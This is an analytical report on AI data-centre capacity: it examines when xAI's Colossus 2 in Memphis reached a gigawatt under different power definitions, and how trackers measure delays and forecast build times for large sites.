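SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, claims to have brought the first cluster online in 91 days. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 233 days before the first cluster came online, so SpaceX must have started counting much later.

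Epoch AI disputed Musk's claim on 19 January. It found that the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little for the planned 550,000 Blackwell GPUs even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

The lower figure, 239 MW, is the power needed by the computers, which Epoch AI calculated months later from SpaceX's prospectus. The first cluster had only a fifth of the planned GPUs, so the chips in service needed less power than the cooling could support, which was up to 350 MW. The extra cooling was probably for the second cluster. The first cluster's total facility power was about 335 MW, which is close to 350 MW only by coincidence.

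The 239 MW figure could be too low for January. SpaceX brought the second cluster online in 64 days. If that count began on 19 October, the cluster was ready by 22 December, and the site would have had 490 MW of IT power when Musk made his claim. That is still less than half a gigawatt, and the cooling could not have supported it at full load.

Some coverage attributed to Epoch AI the opposite of its position. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* credited Epoch AI's analysts with finding that xAI had passed a gigawatt. It also gave the site's supply as seven 35 MW turbines, or 245 MW.

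The latest increase, from 946 to 1,246 MW, came earlier than Epoch AI had expected. In August it projected no growth until 25 February 2027, when a third building would bring the site to 1,531 MW. Epoch AI's late-November summary gives the new total without a breakdown. The extra 300 MW came with 363,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is almost the same ratio as in the previous phase, which suggests about 140,000 more GB300s.

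They may be in a building called MiniHard. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that it was under construction by 23 June and took about five months to build. Those dates would fit Epoch AI's third building, whose roof was half complete on 15 June. If they are the same building, part of it probably opened about three months early. The increase also took the site past the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier for 2026.

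### What the prospectus counts

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, gives chip counts and megawatts for four phases at the two Memphis sites, which it calls Colossus and Colossus II. The last column below shows the ratio of the two figures.

| Phase | Chips | Compute power | Status on 1 June | kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | Online | 1.30 |
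| Colossus II, first cluster | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | Online | 1.91 |
| Colossus II, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | Online | 2.00 |
| Colossus II, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Expected | About 1.8 |

The filing's glossary doesn't define "compute power". Elsewhere, SpaceX defines a related measure, Nameplate Compute Draw, as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw". This measure excludes cooling, power distribution losses and other building loads. The definition doesn't mention network or storage equipment, so the measure could be either server power or IT power.

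SpaceX's figure of 1,300 watts per H100 supports Epoch AI's reading of compute power as server power. Patel and Nishball calculate that an H100 needs about 1,275 watts of server power or 1,400 watts of IT power, and SpaceX's figure is much closer to the first. The figures are rounded, so this is good evidence but not proof.

SpaceX also claims that the two sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", and gives the same figure for Nameplate Compute Draw on 31 March 2026. The clusters it describes as online add up to less than that. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power, which is about 298 MW of server power. Adding 430 MW for the first two clusters at Colossus 2 gives 728 MW, about 270 MW less than SpaceX's figure.

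The most likely explanation is that Nameplate Compute Draw includes GPUs once they are installed, whether or not they are running. If racks for about two-thirds of the next phase were already installed, they would account for the gap. SpaceX counts the GPUs in all its data centres, so smaller sites could also contribute. The company's figure was also higher than Epoch AI's in 2025. Bavto (2026), reporting on a SpaceX earnings call, gives 400 MW for the second quarter, when Epoch AI put Colossus 1's IT power at 278 MW.

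Two other terms make the claim to be first easier to satisfy. SpaceX describes its cluster as "gigawatt-scale", which the glossary applies to anything "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". That definition would include a half-built campus designed to use a gigawatt, or a power line designed to carry one. SpaceX also calls the cluster "coherent" but does not define the word. The glossary describes the Colossus II data centres, in Memphis and Southaven, as "part of" this cluster, which suggests that the cluster includes Colossus 1.

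### The date under each definition

The table applies the earlier definitions to Epoch AI's estimates, using a peak PUE of 1.4 for both sites. Where it gives a range of dates, the range starts with the last evidence that the site was below a gigawatt and ends with the first evidence that it was above.

| Definition | Colossus 2 in January 2026 | Colossus 2 passes 1 GW | Colossus 1 and 2 together pass 1 GW |
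|---|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | Over 1 GW | By September 2025 | By September 2025 |
| Chip power | 132 MW | Not yet | Not yet |
| Server power | 210 MW | 15 June to late November 2026 | 6 April to 15 June 2026 |
| IT power | 239 MW | 15 June to late November 2026 | 6 April to 15 June 2026 |
| Total facility power | 335 MW | 6 April to 15 June 2026 | 13 January to 6 April 2026 |
| Estimated average draw | 201–268 MW | Probably by late November 2026 | Probably by 15 June 2026 |

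In January, Musk's claim was true only of the site's announced capacity. Adding Colossus 1 and the power used for cooling would have brought the total to 811 MW. Even if the computers at Colossus 2 had used all 350 MW of the site's cooling capacity, the two sites' total facility power would still have been below a gigawatt, at 966 MW.

Epoch AI's forecast of a gigawatt by May was roughly right for total facility power, which had passed a gigawatt by 15 June, but too early for IT power. The date for total facility power does not depend much on the assumed PUE, since 946 MW of IT power implies more than a gigawatt in total at any ratio above 1.06. The date for IT power is less certain. Given the general error in Epoch AI's estimates, there is about a one in five chance that Colossus 2's IT power was still below a gigawatt in late November.

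SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data centre in September 2025, before the first cluster was running, and Knuhtsen and colleagues cited that claim in November 2026 as part of a "pioneering track record". SemiAnalysis was right that the site would reach a gigawatt, but whether it was the first depends on which power is counted. Amazon's New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of total facility power before Colossus 2 did, with 1,092 MW by the end of March 2026, when Colossus 2 had less than 700 MW. Colossus 2 was first by server power, because New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power includes network and storage equipment, without which it is only about 910 MW.

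It is unknown whether Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of IT power before or after New Carlisle, which Epoch AI says reached it on 19 October 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that by mid-June the two sites together had 1,128 MW of working server power and 1,286 MW of IT power. On those estimates, SpaceX's claim of about a gigawatt across both sites had become true of server power. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) rounds the IT figure to 1.29 GW and describes the two sites as one "machine", but Epoch AI lists them as separate data centres.

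By then, different companies were using the chips at the two sites. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 MW, and Epoch AI assumes it was using them by 1 June. According to a passage from the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Colossus 2 is the training site for SpaceXAI's Grok 5 model, and Anthropic has access to capacity at both sites for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could in theory run one job across both, but SpaceXAI could no longer use them as a single gigawatt cluster for Grok. Colossus 2 has at least three users, including the coding company Cursor, so its 1,246 MW may not all be available to one job.

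### Turbines and batteries

Most of the power for Colossus 2 has come from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported in September 2025 that xAI had arranged for 1,140 MW of turbines for its Memphis sites. About 240 MW was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between xAI and the turbine company Solaris would own the other 900 MW. Only about 460 MW was installed or under construction. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

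Mississippi has since upheld an air permit for 41 turbines at Southaven with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), but the permit doesn't establish how many are running. Epoch AI estimates that the turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power in June. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would require about 1,260 MW of generation, so the plant may already have been close to its permitted size. However, the permit doesn't strictly cap the site's supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how xAI used truck-mounted turbines to bypass both the grid and the permitting process.

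The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was a minor supplier, providing less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined in August. Cleanview estimates that the substations at Colossus 1 alone can deliver 300 MW, so adding up substation capacity would have overstated the actual supply.

These figures cast doubt on whether all 1,246 MW of IT power could run in late November without a new power source. The whole facility would need 1,744 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1,495 MW at 1.2. The permitted turbines and MLGW's entire supply to both sites come to less than 1,360 MW, enough for about 970 to 1,130 MW of IT power. Keeping some turbines in reserve would leave even less. Epoch AI defines its capacity figures as power that a site "can already draw", so 1,246 MW requires either turbines beyond the 41 permitted or the new grid connection.

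Batteries could fill the gap for a day or two at most before they had to recharge. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, in a satellite image from July. According to Cleanview, the 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 can deliver about 120 MW, and at that rate 720 could deliver about 730 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in November that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2. When full, those batteries could cover a shortfall of 135 to 385 MW for roughly 15 to 44 hours, or power the whole site at peak load for about three and a half hours. SpaceX lists a "gigawatt-scale" battery installation among its achievements, separately from its claim about the cluster.

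### The connection to TVA

On 29 November Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, "at half a megavolt", or 500 kV. He said the link "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". The post is evidence of work on a connection and of its intended capacity, but it doesn't show how much power the site was drawing.

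On 20 August, TVA's board approved a request for more than 100 MW from MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the site, but did not disclose the terms. That figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict Musk's claim, but it doesn't confirm a gigawatt either. Dan Pratt of TVA said MZX Tech would buy power directly from TVA and SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers, according to Voltgrid News. SpaceXAI therefore controls much of the schedule, which it hasn't published.

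Two days after Musk's post, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had "officially plugged into" the grid, "adding nearly a gigawatt of demand". The article treated the connection as proof that the site was drawing power, and the link's capacity as the site's demand. A live 500 kV line with no load carries almost no current, while delivering a gigawatt requires about 1,150 amperes in each of its three phases. A meter reading would show how much power the site was drawing.

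"Additional" power is also ambiguous. The link could raise total supply to around 2.2 GW if SpaceXAI keeps all the turbines running, but it will add much less if SpaceXAI keeps some of them only as backup.

In a post on 6 December, Musk predicted that Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Doubling would bring it to about 2.5 GW, more than the permitted turbines, the TVA link and MLGW could supply together, even if cooling used no power. SpaceX could install enough chips to use that much power, but it would need more generating capacity to run them all.

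### How the ranking changed

Colossus 2 lost first place in Epoch AI's ranking by IT power and regained it within about three months. The last column gives the estimated chance that Colossus 2 really was larger than New Carlisle, assuming that the errors for the two sites are independent and of the usual size.

| Date | Colossus 2 (MW) | New Carlisle (MW) | First place | Chance that Colossus 2 was larger |
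|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 946 | 910 | Colossus 2 | 54% |
| 6 November 2026 | 946 | 1,037 | New Carlisle | 40% |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,037 | Colossus 2 | 69% |

New Carlisle took the lead when Epoch AI counted two more buildings there as operational, on a date it had estimated with a rule of thumb. The second change in the ranking could reflect recent growth at Colossus 2, or growth that had happened weeks earlier. On 6 November the ranking still used the June estimate for Colossus 2, so New Carlisle may not actually have been ahead. In H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 stayed ahead throughout, because its June figure of 1.112 million was already higher than any other site's in late November.

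A tracker who overwrites old figures loses the information needed to explain changes like these. For each estimate, it is worth keeping:

- **The date it describes and the date of publication.** January 2026 needs two entries for Colossus 2, one published that month and the other after the prospectus.
- **The quantity.** Without the labels "cooling capacity" and "IT power", the change from 350 to 239 MW looks like a shrinking site.
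- **The evidence, with a saved copy.** Companies amend filings and trackers update their pages, sometimes without leaving the old version online.
- **The reason for the change.** Construction, new evidence about the past, a corrected mistake and a new definition can all move a number by the same amount.

The record should also state the rule for dating milestones. Epoch AI's chart of construction times gives the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached each threshold, because filings and images arrive only intermittently. The entry for Colossus 2's gigawatt of IT power should be a range from 15 June to late November 2026, until a dated image or a disclosure from SpaceX narrows it.

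## How much announced capacity arrives on time

Colossus 2 probably gained its latest 300 MW about three months earlier than Epoch AI had projected. Many other sites are running late, and in 2026 three data firms disagreed publicly about how many. The firms disagreed partly about facts, but mostly because they counted different projects and compared them with different dates.

### Following a fixed list

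The fairest way to measure delay is to follow a cohort, a list of projects that the tracker fixes at the start and doesn't change afterwards. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a date, such as 1 January 2026, and list every project that companies then expected to open within a set period.
2. For each project, record the promised date, the megawatts due by that date, the kind of power they measure and the stage of construction.
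3. When a company changes its plans, add the new date or size and keep the old one.
4. After the period ends, split the promised megawatts into those that arrived on time, those that arrived late, those still to come and those the company has cut or cancelled.

Large campuses open in stages, so the list should include only the megawatts due in the period. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Cloudburst, a planned 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas. Its developer promised 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates include all 1.2 GW in that year's total, 24 times the promised amount.

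Discarding the original target dates can also hide delays. Of 110 data-centre projects due in 2025, 26 percent ran late and 10 percent quietly revised their target dates, according to Semafor's account of a report by Sightline Climate. If the two groups don't overlap, 36 percent missed their original dates, but someone who kept only the latest dates would have counted 26 percent as late.

The answer depends even more on which projects are on the list. Suppose companies have promised five projects for the same year.

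| Project | Promised (MW) | Signed grid agreement | Under construction at the start | Working by the promised date (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | No | No | 0, cancelled |
| B | 500 | Yes | No | 0, late |
| C | 300 | Yes | Yes | 200, the rest late |
| D | 100 | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| E | 100 | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The on-time rate can then be anything from 20 to 80 percent.

| Projects counted | Fully on time, by project | On time, by megawatt |
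|---|---|---|
| All announcements | 2 of 5 (40%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Signed grid agreement | 2 of 4 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Under construction | 2 of 3 (67%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Headlines that 80 percent of capacity failed to arrive and that 80 percent arrived on time could both be accurate. Counting by project makes the result look better when the largest projects fail, as in the first row, and worse when a large project is mostly finished, as in the last row.

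Published figures sometimes mix the share of projects that are late with the share of capacity that is late. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline as saying both that 26 percent of the 2025 projects were late and that 26 percent of expected capacity slipped. Both can be true only if the late projects were about the same size on average as the others.

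### A worked record: Nebius in New Jersey

The Vineland data centre is a good example because its developer, DataOne, published dated targets. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these targets with company disclosures and satellite images. Thermal drones found the site's cooling equipment cold in early June 2026.

| Target set in March 2025 | Promised date | Estimated delivery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
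| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | About 3 months |
| 50 MW in total | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| 100 MW in total | End of 2025 | Delays continuing in June 2026 | Over 5 months |

At the end of 2025 the site had about 25 MW of the 100 MW promised. A second measure accounts for the length of each delay by multiplying capacity by the months it was available. If capacity is counted from the end of each promised month, DataOne's targets implied 200 megawatt-months in 2025 (25 MW for two months and 50 MW for three). The site delivered 50 to 75 megawatt-months, or 25 to 38 percent of that total.

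The dates in the record mark when capacity had its cooling installed. If the promised date was for working computers, the first 25 MW was about eleven months late rather than three, because SynMax's drones first detected warm cooling equipment on 25 June 2026.

DataOne acknowledged the first delay in June 2025, when it moved delivery to August. Late deliveries from a few suppliers stretched the planned four months to six, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took even longer. In September an executive said the full 50 MW building was about to be ready, but half the chillers were still missing in mid-December.

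DataOne's building was late, but it took ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues call "very fast relative to industry standards". If DataOne had promised it in twelve months, it would have been early. An on-time rate therefore depends on how ambitious companies' promises are as well as on how fast they build, so it would be a mistake to rank builders by it.

### Three firms, three measures

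SynMax judged that almost 40 percent of US data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The Financial Times published the finding on 17 April 2026, according to the news digest Delfineo (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that the analysis involved checking satellite images against public statements, permits and interviews.

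The 40 percent figure was a forecast, because most of the projects had not yet reached their promised dates in April. It cannot be fully checked until the end of March 2027, three months after the last projects were due. It also depends on the source of the promised dates. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) takes them from companies' guidance to investors or from the database of SynMax's partner IIR Energy, which had the Vineland building starting in October 2025. If an entry in that database is too optimistic, a project could look late against a date its owner never gave.

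SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* reports more than 2,600 projects at some 680 locations, nearly four per location, so many "projects" must be single buildings or phases. A delayed gigawatt campus could therefore count as one late project or ten. In the same post, from January, SynMax expected capacity in 2026 to fall at least 4 GW short of a 22.6 GW target. That shortfall is about 18 percent of the targeted capacity, less than half the later figure for projects.

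These two results need not conflict, even if every project is the same size. A building due in March that opens in August is five months late but still counts towards the year's total, while one due in November that opens in January misses the year by being only two months late.

Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 data centres worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. At least 16 GW, in about 140 projects, was due in 2026, and Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of that year's capacity to be delayed beyond the end of the year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that 5 GW of this was under construction and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that companies had not disclosed how a quarter of the 140 projects would get power.

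Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with the typical build time it gives of 12 to 18 months. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW arrived late, 8 to 11 GW would still open in 2026, and 3 to 6 GW of that would have to come from sites with no visible construction early in the year. Either the forecast was too optimistic or work had already started at some of those sites.

By April, Bloomberg had published Sightline figures for the United States alone, with about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Sightline had recorded only nine cancelled projects, but other outlets used these figures to claim that half of American data centres were delayed or cancelled. Sightline's analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record of nearly 6 GW.

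In a June reply for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's list was full of speculative projects from inexperienced developers, which a careful forecast would never have placed in 2026. One example is Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026, although satellite images showed no physical progress. Another is a 400 MW campus in Texas that APR Energy announced, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for partners and customers. SemiAnalysis expects projects like these to arrive in 2028 or later. A project usually leaves this risky stage once it has at least two of three things: land, a defined source of power and approved permits.

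SemiAnalysis also reported that its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1 percent for the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for colocation.

| Firm | What it compared | Result | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax | Visible construction with promised dates | Almost 40% of US projects due in 2026 at risk of being over three months late | Satellite data and thermal drone flights, with earnings analysis for investors |
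| Sightline Climate | Announced capacity with signs of construction | 30–50% of 2026 capacity worldwide likely to miss the year | Market intelligence for owners, builders and financiers of energy projects |
| SemiAnalysis | Its current forecast with its earlier forecast | About 1% change for hyperscalers' own sites | Industry models for investors, technology companies and suppliers |

All three firms have a commercial interest in the dispute. News of delays helps SynMax and Sightline sell ways to anticipate them, and SemiAnalysis benefits if customers conclude that cheaper data is unreliable. SynMax's June post ends by inviting investors to ask which companies are most exposed. Sightline published its estimate in the press release for a new newsletter, and SemiAnalysis reserves part of its rebuttal for paying subscribers.

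SemiAnalysis is probably right that Sightline's figure of 5 GW was too low. It says that the two largest hyperscalers together had more than that under construction, not counting buildings by outside developers. Epoch AI's estimates partly support this. In 2026 Stargate Abilene and the two Fairwater sites added about 1.3 GW of IT power, and Colossus 2 added another 456 MW between April and June. With cooling, that comes to 2.3 GW at four sites, nearly half of what Sightline counted for the whole world. Sightline's count may be low partly because it covers only projects announced since 2024. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so such a list would miss older projects that were due to open in 2026.

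However, the 1 percent figure doesn't show that SynMax is wrong. A forecast that already allows for delays won't change when they happen, even if every company misses its promised date. Early projects can also offset late ones in a total, and SynMax found several projects ahead of public expectations in June. A stable forecast can also be inaccurate. SemiAnalysis cites as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. That prediction matched CoreWeave's guidance at the time, but the company had already reached 1.7 GW in September.

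SemiAnalysis' approach is better for estimating how much capacity will exist at the end of a year. SynMax's comparison is more relevant for deciding how far to trust a company's date, and it is consistent with the missed dates that SemiAnalysis itself documents at Vineland, at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, and at Project Jupiter.

SynMax's warning about 2027 looks more serious than its figure for 2026. In January it had seen no land clearing at 79 percent of the projects due in 2027. In June it reported that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about a year and a half ahead. Much of the group due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared land at the same stage.

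### Shackelford and Milam by December 2026

The Financial Times report singled out two Stargate campuses in Texas, and the companies behind them denied any delay. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule", naming both campuses and Abilene. Oracle said each of its data centres for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary developing Milam, made a similar statement about that site.

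Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford site, had promised only the first of ten buildings for the second half of 2026, according to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*. Tom's Hardware gave that date for the entire 1.4 GW project. Each building has 140 MW of IT power, so Tom's Hardware overstated the capacity due in 2026 by a factor of ten.

In April SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 if construction went at a typical pace. A Texas state filing gives 15 February 2027 as the expected completion date, about six weeks after Vantage's deadline. If that date holds, the building will be late, but by less than the three months SynMax used as its threshold. Vantage also promised only to hand over the building to its tenant. Epoch AI allows another six months for commissioning and installation, and expects the first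 140 MW to be operational in August 2027.

The latest report on the site supports neither a complete denial nor the worst forecast. In *Texas Clears the Way*, Thomas (2026) described construction on 20 November as well under way and mentioned no finished building. The day before, the site's power supplier had received a permit for 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 MW. This replaced a permit for 709 MW, which would have powered less than half of the campus. The first building needs only about 200 MW including cooling, so the smaller permit did not hold it up.

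The deadline for Milam has not yet passed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam and a smaller site in Lordstown, Ohio, would reach a combined 1.5 GW over the next 18 months, or by about March 2027, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Epoch AI expects no more than 0.3 GW at Lordstown, which leaves about 1.2 GW for Milam.

Meeting that date now looks very unlikely. A satellite image from March 2026 showed the frame and part of the roof of one building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) listed no power online at the site in July and projected full operation at the end of 2028, 21 months after OpenAI's date. Regulatory filings indicated that the developer would deliver the first building by October 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In a 2026 cohort, that building's status would be recorded as "unknown" rather than guessed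 from the March image.

OpenAI's claim fits Abilene best, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. But in April, Epoch AI had moved its estimated date for the last two from July to November. This corrected an outside estimate, so a tracker who records it as a four-month delay may be measuring against a date the companies never set.

### The Texas grid queue

Grid connection requests are an even weaker guide than announcements to how much capacity will arrive on time. In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large loads, more than 87 percent of them from data centres. The record demand on its grid is about 85 GW. The requests had grown to 438 GW by June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and 474 GW by early August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests,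 Texas hits pause*).

ERCOT doesn't expect all of this load to appear. Its forecasts imply that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says these forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data-centre requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

Many requests are duplicates, because a place in the queue is cheap and missing one can delay a project by years. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Large operators therefore hold land in several places, and if they meet opposition in one county, they withdraw and build elsewhere. If a cloud company wants a single 1 GW campus but requests power for it at three sites, and two independent developers each request 1 GW in the hope of winning the company as a tenant, the queue shows 5 GW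 for one campus.

SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of the April total as "phantom" data-centre demand. It seems to take seriously the remaining 46 GW or so of data-centre requests, about an eighth of the data-centre total.

Texas Senate Bill 6 is meant to remove the weakest requests early. It introduces the $100,000 study fee, requires proof of site control, and makes applicants accept that their supply can be curtailed. Applicants must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which is the requirement aimed most directly at duplicates. The fee alone can hardly deter a serious company. Epoch AI estimates that building costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the fee for a one-gigawatt site is less than $3 per million dollars of building cost, and a well-funded developer could pay it at a dozen sites.

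Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed once the law took effect. The totals don't show this, since the queue grew by about 64 GW between April and early August. The quality of new requests may have improved even as their number rose, or developers may have hurried to file before the deadline for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on a cohort of individual requests, not just the queue total.

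The Batch Zero list is narrower. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, expected 14 GW of its projects to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

A government decision can also delay sound projects. On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request in the queue and paused new connections. Developers that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A slippage record should therefore list the cause of each delay, to distinguish a finished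 building waiting for permission to connect from a site where nothing has been built.

Capacity can also grow by more than the amount in the queue. According to Thomas, data centres in Texas have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas generation, and a site that generates its own power can open without waiting for a grid connection.

### What the databases leave out

Epoch AI's database can't be used to calculate an on-time rate for announced capacity, because it adds a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. It omits projects that never get that far, so the result would resemble the bottom row of the invented example, where 80 percent of the megawatts arrived on time.

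The database is also incomplete, which limits any total drawn from it. Epoch AI reports that the 99 sites in the database had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power in late November 2026. It estimates the database's coverage at 46 percent (30 to 79 percent) by comparing the computing at these sites with a worldwide total from its data on chip sales.

If the missing sites used the same power per unit of computing as those in the database, the world would have about 34 GW (range 20 to 52 GW) of IT power in AI data centres. The true figure could well be in the upper part of that range, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, whose older chips need more power for the same computing. It also misses many sites below 100 MW, whose combined power could be large.

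The database's coverage of gigawatt sites is probably much better than 46 percent, because Epoch AI mostly prioritises sites by computing capacity and a campus that size is hard to build without attracting news reports or appearing in satellite images. The count of two sites above a gigawatt of IT power is therefore less likely to omit sites than the worldwide total is. The risk of omission is greater outside the United States, where the database lists fewer sites and draws on fewer permits.

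Subtracting last year's total capacity in Epoch AI's database from this year's would treat newly discovered capacity as newly built. The database went from 13 sites to 99 in about a year, and many of the additions were already running when Epoch AI found them. To measure how much capacity companies added, a tracker should compare each site's estimated power on the two dates and include in the earlier total the sites that Epoch AI discovered later.

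## Forecasting when a site will reach a gigawatt

Companies' own dates are often too early, so forecasters need an independent estimate of when a site will reach a gigawatt. They usually start from how long similar sites took, then adjust for whatever the site still lacks.

### How long similar sites took

Epoch AI dates three events at each site: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and when total facility power first reaches a gigawatt. In November 2025, it estimated that the time from the first event to the last ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. No site had reached a gigawatt by then, so the end date of every interval was a forecast. The shortest interval, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which took 13 to 16 months.

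The intervals below come from Epoch AI's later records. They start when land clearing begins and use Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to IT power.

| Site | Clearing began | First operation | 1 GW of total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 13–16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months, unconfirmed |
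| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | Up to 58 months, projected |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | 41 months | 63 months, projected |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 months | No date |

The median time for the three sites that have probably reached a gigawatt is 25 months. With all six sites included, the median is between 29 and 58 months. A forecast based only on finished sites will be too optimistic because it leaves out the slow ones. The slowest cases are imperfect guides too, because Meta didn't turn Prometheus into an AI site until 2025 and Microsoft paused part of its Wisconsin project.

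Forecasting from a later stage gives a narrower range. Colossus 2 took six to eight months to go from first operation to a gigawatt, New Carlisle took nine and Abilene took about thirteen. Epoch AI similarly expects the next buildings at New Carlisle to start operating in March 2028, because several foundations and a substation were visible there in May 2026 and earlier buildings took 22 months to go from that state to operation.

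### Scoring the November 2025 forecasts

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites "likely" to pass a gigawatt of total facility power in 2026 and predicted the month for each.

| Site | Forecast | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 6 April to 15 June 2026 | 2–4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 763 MW in late November | Not reached |
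| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 811 MW in late November | Not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1 November 2026, unconfirmed | 3–4 months late |

All five forecasts were too early. Two of the sites passed a gigawatt in 2026, Abilene probably did too, and the other two almost certainly had not by late November. In May, Quartz (2026) still reported that five sites would reach a gigawatt that year.

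The two misses don't depend on the exact ratio of facility power to IT power. Prometheus would need a ratio of 1.48 to reach a gigawatt and Fairwater Atlanta would need 1.57, both well above the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for companies of this kind. An unofficial copy of Epoch AI's data on DC Radar, from around the end of May, appears to list 531 MW of facility power for Prometheus. The computing capacity listed beside it implies a ratio of about 1.2. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's May update, reported 1.1 GW for New Carlisle, which matches 910 MW of IT power at the same ratio.

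The three sites that reached a gigawatt took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long from the date of the forecast as Epoch AI had expected. That is a useful correction for similar forecasts, though it comes from only three cases, and the longest expected wait was only eight months. Epoch AI gave no probabilities, so its confidence can't be scored. The later estimates of when the sites reached a gigawatt are also Epoch AI's own, and New Carlisle's March date is based on how long earlier buildings took rather than on an image from that month.

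### Real delay and revised estimates

A forecast can miss because construction ran late or because the forecaster was wrong about the site. Construction was behind the forecast at both New Carlisle and Abilene. At New Carlisle, some generators still looked incomplete on 9 February. Abilene needed seven working buildings to pass a gigawatt, but in late July Epoch AI had confirmed no more than four, and interior work was continuing in the others.

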